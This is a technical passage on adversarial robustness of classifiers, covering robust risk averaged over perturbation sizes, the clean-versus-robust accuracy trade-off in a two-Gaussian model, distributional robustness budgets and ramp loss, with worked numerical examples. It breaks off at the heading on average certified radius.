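# Robust risk averaged over perturbation sizes, and the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy

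## Clean risk, robust risk and a model with two Gaussian classes

A classifier is a rule that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, such as "cat" or "dog" to a photograph. People usually judge it by its error rate on new inputs from the same source as its training data. Even when that rate is very low, tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input can change the label it assigns. Adversarial robustness is the study of classifiers under such changes. Most work in the field fixes a single maximum size for the changes an attacker may make and looks for the classifier with the lowest error rate against all attacks up to that size.

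It is usually unclear which perturbation size to choose, and a classifier tuned to withstand large perturbations may do worse on unaltered inputs. One response is to average the error rate over a range of sizes, weighting each size by how much it matters. The simplest such average combines the error on unaltered inputs with the error at one chosen size. Nobody can write down the classifier that minimises an average like this for real images, but Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) did so for a small model with two bell-shaped classes in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*.

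### Two error rates

Write an input as a vector x of p numbers (pixel brightnesses, say) and its correct label as y. A classifier f maps every possible x to a label. Its clean risk is the probability that it errs on a random example:

R(f, 0) = P( f(x) ≠ y ).

Now suppose an attacker who knows the classifier, the input and the label may add to x any vector δ whose size ‖δ‖ is at most ε. The number ε is the perturbation radius. The robust risk is the probability that at least one permitted change produces an error:

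R(f, ε) = P( f(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ).

The attacker chooses the worst change for each example separately, and robust risk averages the resulting losses over examples. Since δ = 0 is always permitted, robust risk is never below clean risk, and it never decreases as ε grows. The definition also keeps the label fixed whatever the attacker does. This seems harmless when ε is too small for a person to notice the change, but it is more debatable at large ε, where a changed input may look like it belongs to the other class.

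In practice, the gap between clean and robust accuracy is wide. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) cites results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. One method reached over 99% accuracy with no attacker, while another, trained for robustness, reached 71% when the attacker could shift every colour value by 8 steps on a scale of 255.

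### Why robust risk is harder to minimise

Each possible input contributes separately to clean risk, and the label chosen at x affects only the contribution of x. The classifier that picks the most probable label at every input, called the Bayes classifier, therefore minimises clean risk.

Robust risk does not split up this way. The label at x affects every example within distance ε of x, because an attacker can move any of those examples to x, so the choice of label at x has to take account of the choices nearby. Frank describes this geometrically for two labels, with A as the set of inputs labelled +1. A negative example counts as an error when it lies in A or within ε of it, so A effectively expands by ε on all sides. The complement of A expands in the same way for positive examples.

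Dobriban and colleagues illustrate the difference with three classes on a line. The classes have normal distributions with variance 1, centred at −μ, 0 and μ, and make up 35%, 30% and 35% of the data. The Bayes classifier gives the middle class an interval around 0. In their example a classifier that drops the middle class altogether, and simply splits the line at 0, has lower robust risk. The extreme case shows why this can happen. If the middle interval is narrower than 2ε, every point in it lies within ε of an edge, so the attacker already wins on every middle-class example. The interval then protects nobody, and it gives the attacker a nearer target for examples of the two outer classes. (Three classes bring further complications, which come up again where linear classifiers stop being enough.)

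### Norms and linear classifiers

Two norms are common measures of the size of a perturbation δ. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared coordinates. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. The set of all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is the norm ball of radius ε, which is a round ball for ℓ2 and a cube for ℓ∞. Neither norm is a perfect model of human perception, but each makes the attacker's powers explicit (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). The two norms can give very different values when there are many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and moving each of them by 8/255 gives a change with ℓ∞ norm 0.031 but ℓ2 norm 1.74.

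A linear classifier with weights w and threshold c labels an input x as +1 when the weighted sum w·x is at least c, and as −1 otherwise. A rule that gives every input the same label counts as the limiting case where c is plus or minus infinity.

For these classifiers, adding δ to x changes the weighted sum by w·δ. The largest change an attacker can make within radius ε is ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm, the maximum of w·z over all z with ‖z‖ ≤ 1. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of ℓ∞ is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values, because an ℓ∞ attacker can push every coordinate in the harmful direction at once. With 100 weights all equal to 1 and a radius of 0.1, an ℓ2 attacker can shift the sum by 1 and an ℓ∞ attacker by 10.

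A correctly labelled x is therefore safe when w·x differs from c by more than ε‖w‖\*. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) gives one-line proofs for both norms. The distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x − c| / ‖w‖\*, so the condition is that this distance exceeds ε. For linear rules, we can therefore check x against all of the infinitely many attacks with a subtraction instead of a search.

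### The two-Gaussian model

The model of Dobriban and colleagues has two labels, +1 and −1. A proportion π of examples is positive. Given the label, the input has a normal distribution centred at yμ with the identity matrix I as its covariance:

x | y ~ N(yμ, I), with P(y = +1) = π.

The two classes are thus round clouds of the same shape, centred at μ and −μ. Two numbers summarise the problem: m, the ℓ2 norm of μ, and q = ln((1−π)/π), the log-odds against the positive class. The centres lie 2m apart, and q is zero for balanced classes and positive when positives are the minority. Each class has standard deviation 1 in every direction, so m and ε are both in units of one standard deviation.

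All the information about the label lies along the line through the two centres. Let s be the coordinate of x along the unit vector μ/m. It has mean m for positive examples and −m for negative ones, with variance 1 in both cases. A threshold rule assigns +1 when s ≥ t. An ℓ2 attacker with radius ε can move s by at most ε, and so defeats the rule on positive examples with s below t + ε and on negative examples with s at or above t − ε. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the robust risk of threshold t is

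R(t, ε) = π Φ(t − (m − ε)) + (1 − π) Φ(−t − (m − ε)).

The radius ε appears in this formula only through m − ε. A threshold rule therefore has the same error rate against an attacker of radius ε as it would have with no attacker and each class centre moved ε towards the other.

One could also threshold along some other direction. For weights w of ℓ2 length 1, the same calculation gives the formula with w·μ in place of m. Both terms fall as w·μ rises, and w·μ is largest when w points along μ, so under ℓ2 attacks no other direction does better. (Under ℓ∞ attacks the dual norm of w varies with direction too, and the best direction can depend on ε.)

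### The best classifier at a single radius

Theorem 4.1 of Dobriban and colleagues covers every radius below m. They prove that a threshold rule along μ has the lowest robust risk of all classifiers, including nonlinear ones, and that the best threshold is

t = q / (2(m − ε)).

The first half is the hard part and rests on a geometric property of the normal distribution, taken up below in the section on why linear classifiers suffice. The second half takes a few lines. Raise the threshold by a hair. The rule then loses the positive examples at t + ε, which the attacker can now drag below the threshold, and it saves the negative examples at t − ε. At the optimum these must balance. In the notation of this model, and with φ for the standard normal density, the condition that Frank derives for one-dimensional problems reads

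π φ(t + ε − m) = (1 − π) φ(t − ε + m).

When we take logarithms of both sides, the squared terms cancel, leaving 2(m − ε)t = q. If ε < m, the solution minimizes the risk, because the ratio of the original equation's left side to its right side increases with t. Raising the threshold t therefore reduces the risk until t reaches the solution, and increases it after that.

For ε > m the ratio shrinks with t, and the solution of the same equation is the threshold with the highest risk. The risk keeps falling as the threshold moves from there towards infinity, so the best rule gives every input the label of the larger class. An attacker of radius m or more can move both classes onto the same centre, after which the input carries no information about the label. For this reason, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026)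 assumes a radius below the norm of the mean, which prevents an adversary from cancelling the mean signal completely.

Dobriban and colleagues interpret the optimal rule in two ways. It is the Bayes classifier for a problem in which the mean shrinks from m to m − ε, and also for a problem with the original mean but a stronger class imbalance, in which q grows to q/(1 − ε/m). The lowest robust risk in the original problem equals the lowest clean risk in the problem with the smaller mean, but not in the one with the stronger imbalance.

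### A running example

Dobriban and colleagues plot the case m = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. One example in five is positive, the class centres are two standard deviations apart, and the attacker can move a point a quarter of that distance. Here q = ln 4 ≈ 1.386, so the best threshold is 0.693 with no attacker and 1.386 at radius 0.5. In the second reading above, halving the mean is equivalent to squaring the odds, so the robust rule is the same as the best rule with no attacker if negatives outnumbered positives by 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

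Putting both thresholds into the risk formula gives the figures below, next to those of a rule that labels everything −1.

| Rule | Threshold | Positives missed (clean) | Negatives missed (clean) | Clean risk | Robust risk, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best with no attacker | 0.693 | 37.9% | 4.5% | 0.112 | 0.208 |
| Best at radius 0.5 | 1.386 | 65.0% | 0.9% | 0.137 | 0.186 |
| Always −1 | none | 100% | 0% | 0.200 | 0.200 |

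Moving from the first threshold to the second raises clean risk by about 0.025 and lowers robust risk by about 0.022. The threshold moves away from the larger class because an attacker can push more of that class's examples across the boundary. At threshold 0.693, the attack adds errors on negative examples equal to 5.7% of all data, and errors on positive examples equal to 3.9%. Raising the threshold reduces errors on negative examples but increases them on positive ones. The rule with the lowest robust risk at radius 0.5 misses almost two thirds of the positive examples even without an attack.

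The last row shows a constant rule, which ignores the input, so perturbations cannot change its output and its risk is 0.2 at every radius. At radius 0.5, the Bayes classifier does worse than this rule, and the best classifier beats it by only 0.014. At radius 0.75, the best threshold is 2.77 and its robust risk is 0.1998, so using the input barely reduces the risk.

These results do not depend on how the classifier is trained. The figures assume full knowledge of the two distributions, and Theorem 4.1 covers every possible rule, so in this model more data or a larger neural network cannot remove the conflict between clean and robust accuracy.

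With balanced classes (π = 0.5), by contrast, q is zero and the best threshold is zero at every radius below m. Frank finds the same in one dimension, where the midpoint between the means stays optimal until ε reaches half the distance between them, and constant rules are optimal from there on. Below that radius, one classifier minimises both risks, so there is no trade-off, because reducing the robust risk does not require accepting more errors on clean inputs. The robust risk is still higher than the clean risk. With m = 1, the midpoint rule has a clean risk of 0.159 and a robust risk of 0.309 at radius 0.5.

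The balanced result also depends on the classes being spherical. Kumano studies balanced Gaussian classes with a general covariance matrix Σ, for which the weights of the optimal robust rule are proportional to (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ is a number that grows from zero as the radius grows. If Σ is the identity, this vector points along μ for every τ. If the classes are stretched, its direction generally changes with the radius, and clean and robust accuracy can conflict even though the classes are balanced.

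## What an average over perturbation sizes measures

In the two-Gaussian model with unequal classes, the best threshold changes with the perturbation radius. A designer who has to settle on one classifier before knowing the radius therefore needs a way to weigh the radii against each other. In an appendix, Dobriban and colleagues do this with a radius distribution Q, which is a probability distribution over ε. The averaged robust risk of a classifier f is its mean robust risk over that distribution:

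R(f, Q) = E[ R(f, ε) ], with ε ~ Q.

If Q puts all its weight on one radius, the averaged risk is the ordinary robust risk at that radius, which is the clean risk when the radius is zero.

Their example of such an objective is the sum R(f, 0) + λR(f, ε), for some λ > 0. Dividing it by 1 + λ gives

R(f, 0) / (1 + λ) + λR(f, ε) / (1 + λ),

which is R(f, Q) for a Q with weight 1/(1 + λ) on radius 0 and weight λ/(1 + λ) on radius ε. The division changes the value of the objective but not which classifier minimises it, so λ is just another way to state a probability. With λ = 1 the two radii are equally likely, and with λ = 3 the attacker has radius ε three times out of four.

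In the running example (m = 1, π = 0.2, ε = 0.5), switching from the best rule with no attacker to the best rule at radius 0.5 raises clean risk slightly more than it lowers robust risk. The switch therefore lowers the weighted sum only when λ is above about 1.1.

### Distance to error

There is another way to write R(f, Q), which makes it clearer what the average rewards. Fix f, and for each example let d be its distance to error, the size of the smallest change that makes f err. If f already errs, d is zero. If no change can make f err, d is infinite, as happens with a constant rule on examples of the class it always predicts. An attacker with radius ε succeeds exactly when d ≤ ε, so

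R(f, ε) = P( d ≤ ε ).

Robust risk as a function of ε is therefore the cumulative distribution function of the distance to error. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting robustness this way instead of reporting it at a single radius. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, describe the curve as the distribution of shortest distances between the data and the decision boundaries.

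Now average over ε. The radius is independent of the example, so R(f, Q) is the probability that ε ≥ d when both are random. We can compute that probability by fixing the example first and letting ε vary:

R(f, Q) = E[ P(d ≤ ε) ] = P( ε ≥ d ) = E[ Q([d, ∞)) ].

The last expectation is over examples, and Q([d, ∞)) is the probability that a radius drawn from Q is at least d, so each example adds a penalty that depends only on its distance to error. At a single radius, an example either counts as an error or does not. The average measures graded robustness because, when Q is spread out, the penalty falls in steps or smoothly as the example gets further from an error.

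(The case d = ε needs some care, because a smallest harmful change may not exist. A threshold rule that assigns +1 when s ≥ t errs on a positive example only once s is strictly below t, so a change of size exactly s − t is not quite enough. With continuous data and ordinary boundaries such ties have probability zero. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) uses open balls, which exclude changes of size exactly ε. For pictures with whole-number pixel values the choice can matter, since a change of exactly 8 steps is common when the limit is 8.)

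The identity also makes R(f, Q) convenient to estimate. A minimum-norm attack is an algorithm that searches for the smallest harmful change to an input. After running one on each test example, an evaluator can compute the averaged risk for any Q without attacking the model again. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses attacks of this kind to build curves of robust accuracy. When a search misses the smallest change, it overestimates d. Because the penalty never rises with d, such errors can only make the estimate of R(f, Q) too low, apart from sampling error.

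### How the penalty depends on Q

The penalty g(d) = Q([d, ∞)) equals 1 at d = 0, never increases, and tends to zero as d grows. Conversely, any function with these properties is the penalty for some Q, provided that it takes the higher value wherever it jumps. Choosing a radius distribution is therefore equivalent to choosing how the penalty decreases with distance.

If Q is a point mass at ε₀, g(d) is 1 up to ε₀ and 0 beyond. For the weighted sum, g(d) drops from 1 to λ/(1 + λ) as soon as d is positive, stays there up to ε, and then drops to 0. If Q is uniform on [0, a], g(d) is 1 − d/a up to a and 0 beyond. If Q is exponential with mean τ, g(d) = exp(−d/τ). The table compares four distributions, each with a mean radius of 0.25.

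| Distance to error | Point mass at 0.25 | Half on 0, half on 0.5 | Uniform on [0, 0.5] | Exponential, mean 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (already wrong) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

With the point mass, an example at distance 0.24 counts as an error just as one at 0.01 does, but an example at 0.26 does not. Risse and colleagues warn that a training method can lower the reported error by pushing boundaries just past the chosen radius, without improving robustness much in general. They found possible signs of this in models for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), whose robustness curves change slope at about the radius used in training.

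The weighted sum is only slightly more graded, sorting examples into three groups: wrong, right but breakable within ε, and safe. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* splits robust loss at one radius in the same way, into an error region and a margin area. After the sum is divided by 1 + λ, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a breakable right answer has a loss of λ/(1 + λ). Choosing λ = 1 therefore treats a correct answer that an attacker can overturn as half as bad as a wrong one. As λ grows, this difference shrinks and the normalized sum approaches plain robust risk.

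A uniform Q gives the same credit for every unit of distance up to a, and none after that. Taking the mean of its penalty gives

R(f, Q) = 1 − E[ min(d, a) ] / a,

so minimising the averaged risk maximises the mean distance to error, with each distance capped at a. It also maximises the area under the curve of robust accuracy between 0 and a. The exponential penalty gives most credit to the first small increases in distance but never stops giving some. (It also gives positive probability to radii above m, where robust classification in the Gaussian model is hopeless.)

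The differences between the columns may matter little for a given classifier. In the running example, the averaged risk under the four distributions is between 0.155 and 0.160 for the best rule with no attacker, and between 0.161 and 0.162 for the best rule at radius 0.5. The ranges are narrow because both robustness curves are nearly straight over most of these radii, and the average of a straight line over Q depends only on Q's mean radius.

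### Mean distance is a different measure

It might seem simpler to drop Q and maximise the mean distance to error itself. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, define robustness as a mean distance of this kind, measured to the nearest input at which the predicted label changes. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, study strings of bits, where the size of a change is the number of flipped bits, and prove a discrete relative of the identity above. The mean distance to error equals the sum of 1 − (risk at radius r) over r = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For continuous distances the sum becomes an integral:

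E[d] = ∫ (1 − R(f, ε)) dε, over all ε ≥ 0.

This gives every radius equal weight, which no probability distribution over an infinite range can do, so it is not a true average over radii. In the running example, the rule that always outputs −1 has infinite distance to error on 80% of examples. Because distances are not capped, its mean distance is infinite even though it gets every positive example wrong. Its averaged robust risk is 0.2 under every Q.

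Diochnos and colleagues also separate three meanings of an adversarial error. The label f gives the altered input can differ from the label it gave the original, from the true label of the original, or from the true label of the altered input. Each definition has its own distance and its own version of the identity. In their experiments, the first two definitions gave similar distances, but the third could give a very different one. When a learner recovered the true rule exactly, it mislabeled no inputs, so the third distance was infinite while the other two were finite. In the two-Gaussian model the classes overlap, so an input alone doesn't determine a true label, and robust risk uses the label of the original example. If it counted changes of prediction instead, the objective would no longer include clean errors.

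### When the choice of Q decides the ranking

If one classifier has lower robust risk than another at every radius, it also has lower averaged risk under every Q. If their risk curves cross, each has the lower averaged risk under some choices of Q. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two disjoint sets of radii, there is a data distribution with two classifiers such that one has lower robust risk at every radius in the first set and the other has lower robust risk at every radius in the second.

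Crossings also happen with real models. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, Risse and colleagues compared a network trained on attacked examples with one trained to minimise a provable bound on the robust loss. The first network's robust error was 38% at radius 1/255, 68% at 4/255 and 92% at 8/255. The second's was 43%, 57% and 73%. Averaged over the first two radii, the first network has the lower error only if more than about 69% of the weight is on 1/255. Scionis and colleagues found that changing the radius changes the rank of nearly every defence in a standard ranking. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 attacks, 17 defences moved by at least five places.

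Averaging replaces the choice of one radius with a choice of weights, which someone still has to justify, so it does not settle such cases by itself. However, a small change in the weights can change the averaged risk only slightly.

### Worst case, regret and advance knowledge

The definition of R(f, Q) implies an order of events. The designer first chooses f, knowing Q but not ε. The radius ε is then drawn at random from Q. The attacker moves last, knowing f, the example, its label and ε, and makes the most harmful change within that radius. This attacker faces no penalty for making larger changes, unlike the attackers in the next section. Changing what the designer knows, or how the radius is chosen, gives a different objective.

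If the attacker could also choose the radius ε from some range, the worst case would be the robust risk at the largest radius, because robust risk never decreases with ε. The smaller radii would then have no influence on the choice of classifier.

Minimax regret avoids this by comparing f with the best classifier at each radius. Let R\*(ε) be the lowest robust risk that any classifier achieves at ε. The regret of f at ε is R(f, ε) − R\*(ε), and the designer minimises its largest value. For radii from 0 to 0.5 in the running example, the largest regret is 0.022 for the best rule with no attacker and 0.025 for the best rule at radius 0.5. A threshold of 1.0 keeps the regret to about 0.006 at both ends of the range and lower in between. The designer doesn't need probabilities for the radii, but an unlikely radius at the edge of the range can determine the result.

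If we average the regret instead of taking its maximum, the minimiser is the same as for R(f, Q), because mean regret is R(f, Q) − E[R\*(ε)] and the second term is the same for every f. Scionis and colleagues use a measure close to mean regret. They rank models by their gap, across the range of radii, to a "defense frontier", which is the highest robust accuracy that any model in their comparison reaches at each radius. Because this frontier comes from existing models, it may be well below the accuracy of the best possible classifier.

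A designer who learned ε before choosing the classifier could use a different f for each radius and achieve an averaged risk of E[R\*(ε)]. No single classifier can have a lower averaged risk, and one can match it only if it is optimal at essentially every radius in Q, as the midpoint rule is for balanced round classes and radii below m. Otherwise, not knowing the radius increases the averaged risk by an amount calculated in the section on the optimal threshold.

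### Random changes inside one ball

A fourth alternative keeps the radius fixed and makes the change random. Training on randomly altered copies of the data, a common form of data augmentation, minimises the mean loss over such changes. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) calls a related quantity the "averaged adversarial risk" and shows that it is no higher than worst-case risk. That risk averages over sampled changes, whereas R(f, Q) averages over sizes and takes the worst change at each size.

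Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a compromise between random and worst-case changes. They choose a distribution over the changes in a ball, such as the uniform distribution, and a tolerance ρ. An example counts as an error if the probability that a random change makes f err exceeds ρ:

P over examples of [ P over δ of ( f(x + δ) ≠ y ) > ρ ].

With ρ = 0.01, f has to be right on at least 99% of the ball around an example. With ρ = 0, the objective is the worst case, except that it excludes harmful regions with no volume. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), has a chapter on this framework.

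Counting errors this way gives an objective with jumps, which gradient methods cannot minimise directly. Robey and colleagues replace it with a smoother upper bound, the mean loss over the worst fraction ρ of changes. At each training step they sample random changes to an input, estimate which losses fall in that worst fraction, and update the network to reduce them. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, they report these accuracies, in per cent.

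| Training method | Clean | Mean over random changes | Right on at least 99% of random changes | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38 | 91.31 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Standard, with random changes added | 94.21 | 91.15 | 79.19 | 1.08 |
| Adversarial training | 84.38 | 84.15 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82 | 93.77 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

Robey and colleagues' method is more accurate than the others under random changes and loses almost no clean accuracy, but an attacker who searches for a harmful change can make the network misclassify more than 99% of test images. A network can evidently be right on nearly all of the ball around an input and still have an error somewhere inside it. When Robey and colleagues lowered ρ, accuracy under attack rose and clean accuracy fell, so the usual trade-off between the two returned.

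### Why the trade-off vanishes for random directions only

Robey and colleagues also analyse the two-Gaussian model, with δ uniform in an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. For a linear rule the calculation reduces to a single radius. Take a correctly labelled example at distance d from the boundary. The part of its ball on the wrong side is a spherical cap, the piece that a flat cut at distance d from the centre slices off. Let v be the distance at which the cap contains a fraction ρ of the ball's volume. The example then counts as an error exactly when d is less than v. The probabilistic risk of a linear rule with tolerance ρ is therefore its ordinary robust risk at radius v, and the best threshold among linear rules is

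t = q / (2(m − v)).

At ρ = 0 the cap has no volume and v = ε, which gives the optimal robust rule. At ρ = 1/2 the cut passes through the centre, so v = 0, which gives the Bayes classifier.

In between, v depends heavily on the number of dimensions p. A random point in a high-dimensional ball has a length close to ε, but that length is spread over p coordinates, so its component in any one direction is roughly normal with standard deviation ε/√p. Hence

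v ≈ ε Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) / √p.

For ε = 0.5, ρ = 0.01 and the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, v is about 0.021. In the running example, this moves the best threshold only from 0.693 to 0.708, and the lowest achievable risk is about 0.003 above the clean Bayes risk, compared with 0.074 at ρ = 0. Robey and colleagues prove that for any fixed ρ above zero, this difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√p, and conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy vanishes in high dimension.

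In their result, ε and m stay fixed as p grows. If ε instead grew in proportion to √p, v would not shrink. The ℓ2 length of a change grows this way when every coordinate may move by a fixed amount.

The result also does not carry over to averages over size. The 1/√p comes from the random direction of δ, since almost every direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly parallel to the decision boundary. Under R(f, Q), only the size is random. Once the radius is set, the attacker moves straight towards the boundary and shifts the coordinate s by the full ε, however many other coordinates there are. The risk formula for a threshold rule does not contain p, so its average over ε does not contain p either.

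A designer who knew the radius in advance could at best achieve the lowest risk at each radius, so the average of these lowest risks, E[R\*(ε)], is a lower bound on the averaged risk of any classifier. In the running example, the lowest risks at radii 0 and 0.5 are 0.112 and 0.186, so with equal weights the bound is 0.149. Since Theorem 4.1 of Dobriban and colleagues covers every classifier in any number of dimensions, the averaged risk is always at least 0.037 above the clean Bayes risk.

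## Attack costs, transport budgets and average certified radius

A radius distribution Q need not describe real uncertainty about an attacker. Several objectives introduced for other reasons are also averages over perturbation size, or nearly so. Working out the Q behind each objective makes the objective's merits and faults easier to see.

### An attacker who pays for large changes

Suppose an attacker gains 1 by causing an error and pays c(r) for a change of size r, where c(0) = 0 and c increases with r. On an example with distance to error d, the cheapest successful attack has size d and earns 1 − c(d). If c(d) is above 1, the attacker does better to leave the example alone. If f already errs, the attacker gains 1 for nothing. The expected gain is therefore

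E[ max(0, 1 − c(d)) ].

This is an averaged robust risk with penalty g(d) = max(0, 1 − c(d)). Since g(d) is also the probability that the radius is at least d, the cost function c(d), capped at 1, is the cumulative distribution function of the radius.

A linear cost c(r) = r/a makes Q uniform on [0, a]. A quadratic cost (r/a)² makes small changes cost very little and shifts the weight to larger radii, giving Q a mean of 2a/3. A square-root cost shifts the weight to smaller radii, giving a mean of a/3. The weighted sum R(f, 0) + λR(f, ε) corresponds to a constant cost of 1/(1 + λ) for any change up to ε and a prohibitive cost for larger changes. With λ = 3, the constant cost is a quarter of the attacker's reward.

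With a linear cost, the attacker gains by attacking every example closer than a, so the error rate is R(f, a). The average equals the attacker's gain, which is lower than the error rate because the cost of the attacks is subtracted. A designer who faces only this attacker and cares only about errors should therefore minimise R(f, a) rather than the average. The average becomes an error rate if attackers differ in how much they value an error. If those values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the cost is the same, the largest change an attacker is willing to make is uniform on [0, a].

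### A budget for moving the whole distribution

Distributional robustness limits the attacker in another way. The attacker may replace the distribution of examples with any nearby one, and the designer minimises the worst resulting error rate. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2022), in *Adversarial classification via distributional robustness with Wasserstein ambiguity*, measure nearness by the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest mean distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. With labels fixed, the attacker can change any input by any amount, as long as the mean size of the changes is at most a budget ρ. (This ρ is unrelated to the tolerance in probabilistic robustness.)

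The best attack is greedy. Since all errors count the same, the attacker starts with the correctly classified examples nearest to an error and moves on to more distant ones until the budget runs out at some distance a. The error rate is then P(d ≤ a), the robust risk at radius a. But a depends on the classifier, because the same budget gives a larger a when few examples lie near the boundary.

A duality formula, which Ho-Nguyen and Wright take from earlier work, gives the same worst error as a minimum:

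worst error = min over a > 0 of { ρ/a + E[ max(0, 1 − d/a) ] }.

The expectation is the robust risk averaged uniformly over [0, a]. To see why no attack can do more harm than this, charge the attacker 1/a per unit of distance. For any attack, the error rate minus the charge is at most the expected gain E[max(0, 1 − d/a)] from the linear-cost game. The charge itself is at most ρ/a, and adding the two gives the expression in braces. The greedy attack reaches this bound when a is its stopping distance. There, the distances of the attacked examples add up to ρ, averaged over all the data, so the expression equals ρ/a + P(d ≤ a) − ρ/a, which is P(d ≤ a). (This assumes that distances above zero vary continuously. With a finite sample, the attacker may move a fraction of the last example's probability.)

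A designer who minimises the worst error therefore also minimises a robust risk averaged uniformly over a range [0, a]. The designer sets ρ rather than this range, which the optimisation determines.

In the running example (m = 1, π = 0.2), the formula gives these worst error rates.

| Rule | No attack | Mean budget 0.01 | Mean budget 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best with no attacker | 0.112 | 0.170 | 0.207 |
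| Best at radius 0.5 | 0.137 | 0.181 | 0.207 |
| Always −1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

A budget of 0.025, one fortieth of a standard deviation, nearly doubles the error rate of the Bayes classifier. An ordinary attacker with radius 0.025 would raise it only to 0.116. The greedy attacker does much more damage because it leaves about 90% of the examples alone and moves the rest by up to 0.49. At this budget the constant rule beats the other two.

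Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, use a more general budget that limits the mean of the kth power of the perturbation size. For error rates, the expectation in the dual becomes E[max(0, 1 − (d/a)^k)], so k = 2 gives the quadratic cost above. The mean radius is ka/(k + 1). As k tends to infinity, Q concentrates at a and the attack becomes the ordinary fixed-radius attack, which may move every example by up to the budget. Chu (2026) notes in *Concave Certificates* that the worst-case risk at a given budget never rises with k, so it is highest when the budget limits the mean size (k = 1) and lowest when it fixes the radius.

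With k = 2, Mehrabi and colleagues find no trade-off between clean and worst-case risk for two round Gaussian classes under ℓ2 attacks, but they do find one under ℓ∞ attacks. Their linear rules have no adjustable threshold, so the ℓ2 result agrees with the balanced case at a fixed radius and does not contradict the trade-off in the running example, where only the threshold changes.

### What small and large budgets reward

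On a finite sample, an attacker with a very small budget can move only part of the probability of the nearest correctly classified example. If that example is at distance η from the decision boundary, the attack adds ρ/η to the error rate. The designer should therefore make as few errors as possible and, among classifiers that do so, choose the one with the largest η. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that this maximum-margin classifier is optimal for small enough budgets. With n equally weighted examples and a best margin of γ, "small enough" means below γ/n, which is 0.0005 for a thousand examples and a margin of 0.5. Minimising robust risk at one fixed radius below γ does not guarantee the largest margin, because every classifier with the fewest errors and a margin above that radius has the same robust risk.

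For larger budgets, they describe the solution using conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that averages the outcome over the worst fraction α of cases. Here the worst cases are the examples closest to an error. To cause errors on a fraction α of all examples, the attacker needs a budget of α times the mean distance to error over the closest fraction α, counting existing errors as distance zero. If α is the lowest worst-case error any classifier can achieve at a given budget, the classifiers that achieve it are exactly those with the largest such mean distance. For the Bayes classifier in the running example, a budget of 0.025 gives α = 0.207, and the mean distance over the closest 20.7% of examples is 0.12. The distances of the other examples do not affect the worst-case error at this budget.

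### Ramp loss

For linear classifiers the dual takes a form that standard software can minimise. With weights w and threshold c, the distance to error is max(0, y(w·x − c)) / ‖w‖\*. Multiplying w and c by the same positive number leaves the rule unchanged, so we can choose the scale at which ‖w‖\* = 1/a. Then d/a equals max(0, y(w·x − c)), and the problem becomes

minimise over w and c: ρ‖w‖\* + E[ L( y(w·x − c) ) ],

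where L(r) is 1 for r ≤ 0, 1 − r for r between 0 and 1, and 0 for r ≥ 1. Statisticians call L the ramp loss. The size of the weights encodes the range of radii: small weights mean a large a, and a larger budget favours small weights.

The better-known hinge loss, max(0, 1 − r), equals the ramp loss for r ≥ 0 but keeps growing as r becomes more negative. One badly misclassified example can therefore dominate the total, whereas it adds at most 1 under the ramp loss. Ho-Nguyen and Wright compared the two on 10,000 artificial training points in ten dimensions that a plane separates perfectly. They flipped the labels of about 5%, 10% or 15% of the points and moved those points deeper into the wrong side. As the flipped fraction rose, the hinge-loss classifier's error on clean test data increased sharply, while the ramp-loss classifier's changed much less. The ramp-loss classifier's mean distance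 to error was also at least as large as the hinge-loss classifier's over every fraction of nearest examples. Because the corruptions were in the training data, the experiment mostly measures resistance to mislabelled outliers, not to attacks on a finished classifier.

The ramp loss is not convex, so a descent algorithm may stop at a poor solution. In the experiments, this stopped happening once the sample was large enough. The algorithm reached the same solution from all 20 random starting points with 800 to 1,600 examples in five dimensions and 6,400 to 12,800 in forty. Ho-Nguyen and Wright also prove that there is only one stationary point when the inputs have a spherically symmetric distribution, a plane through the centre determines every label, and the penalty uses the squared ℓ2 norm of w. The theorem does not cover the two-Gaussian model because that model's classes overlap.

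### Average certified radius

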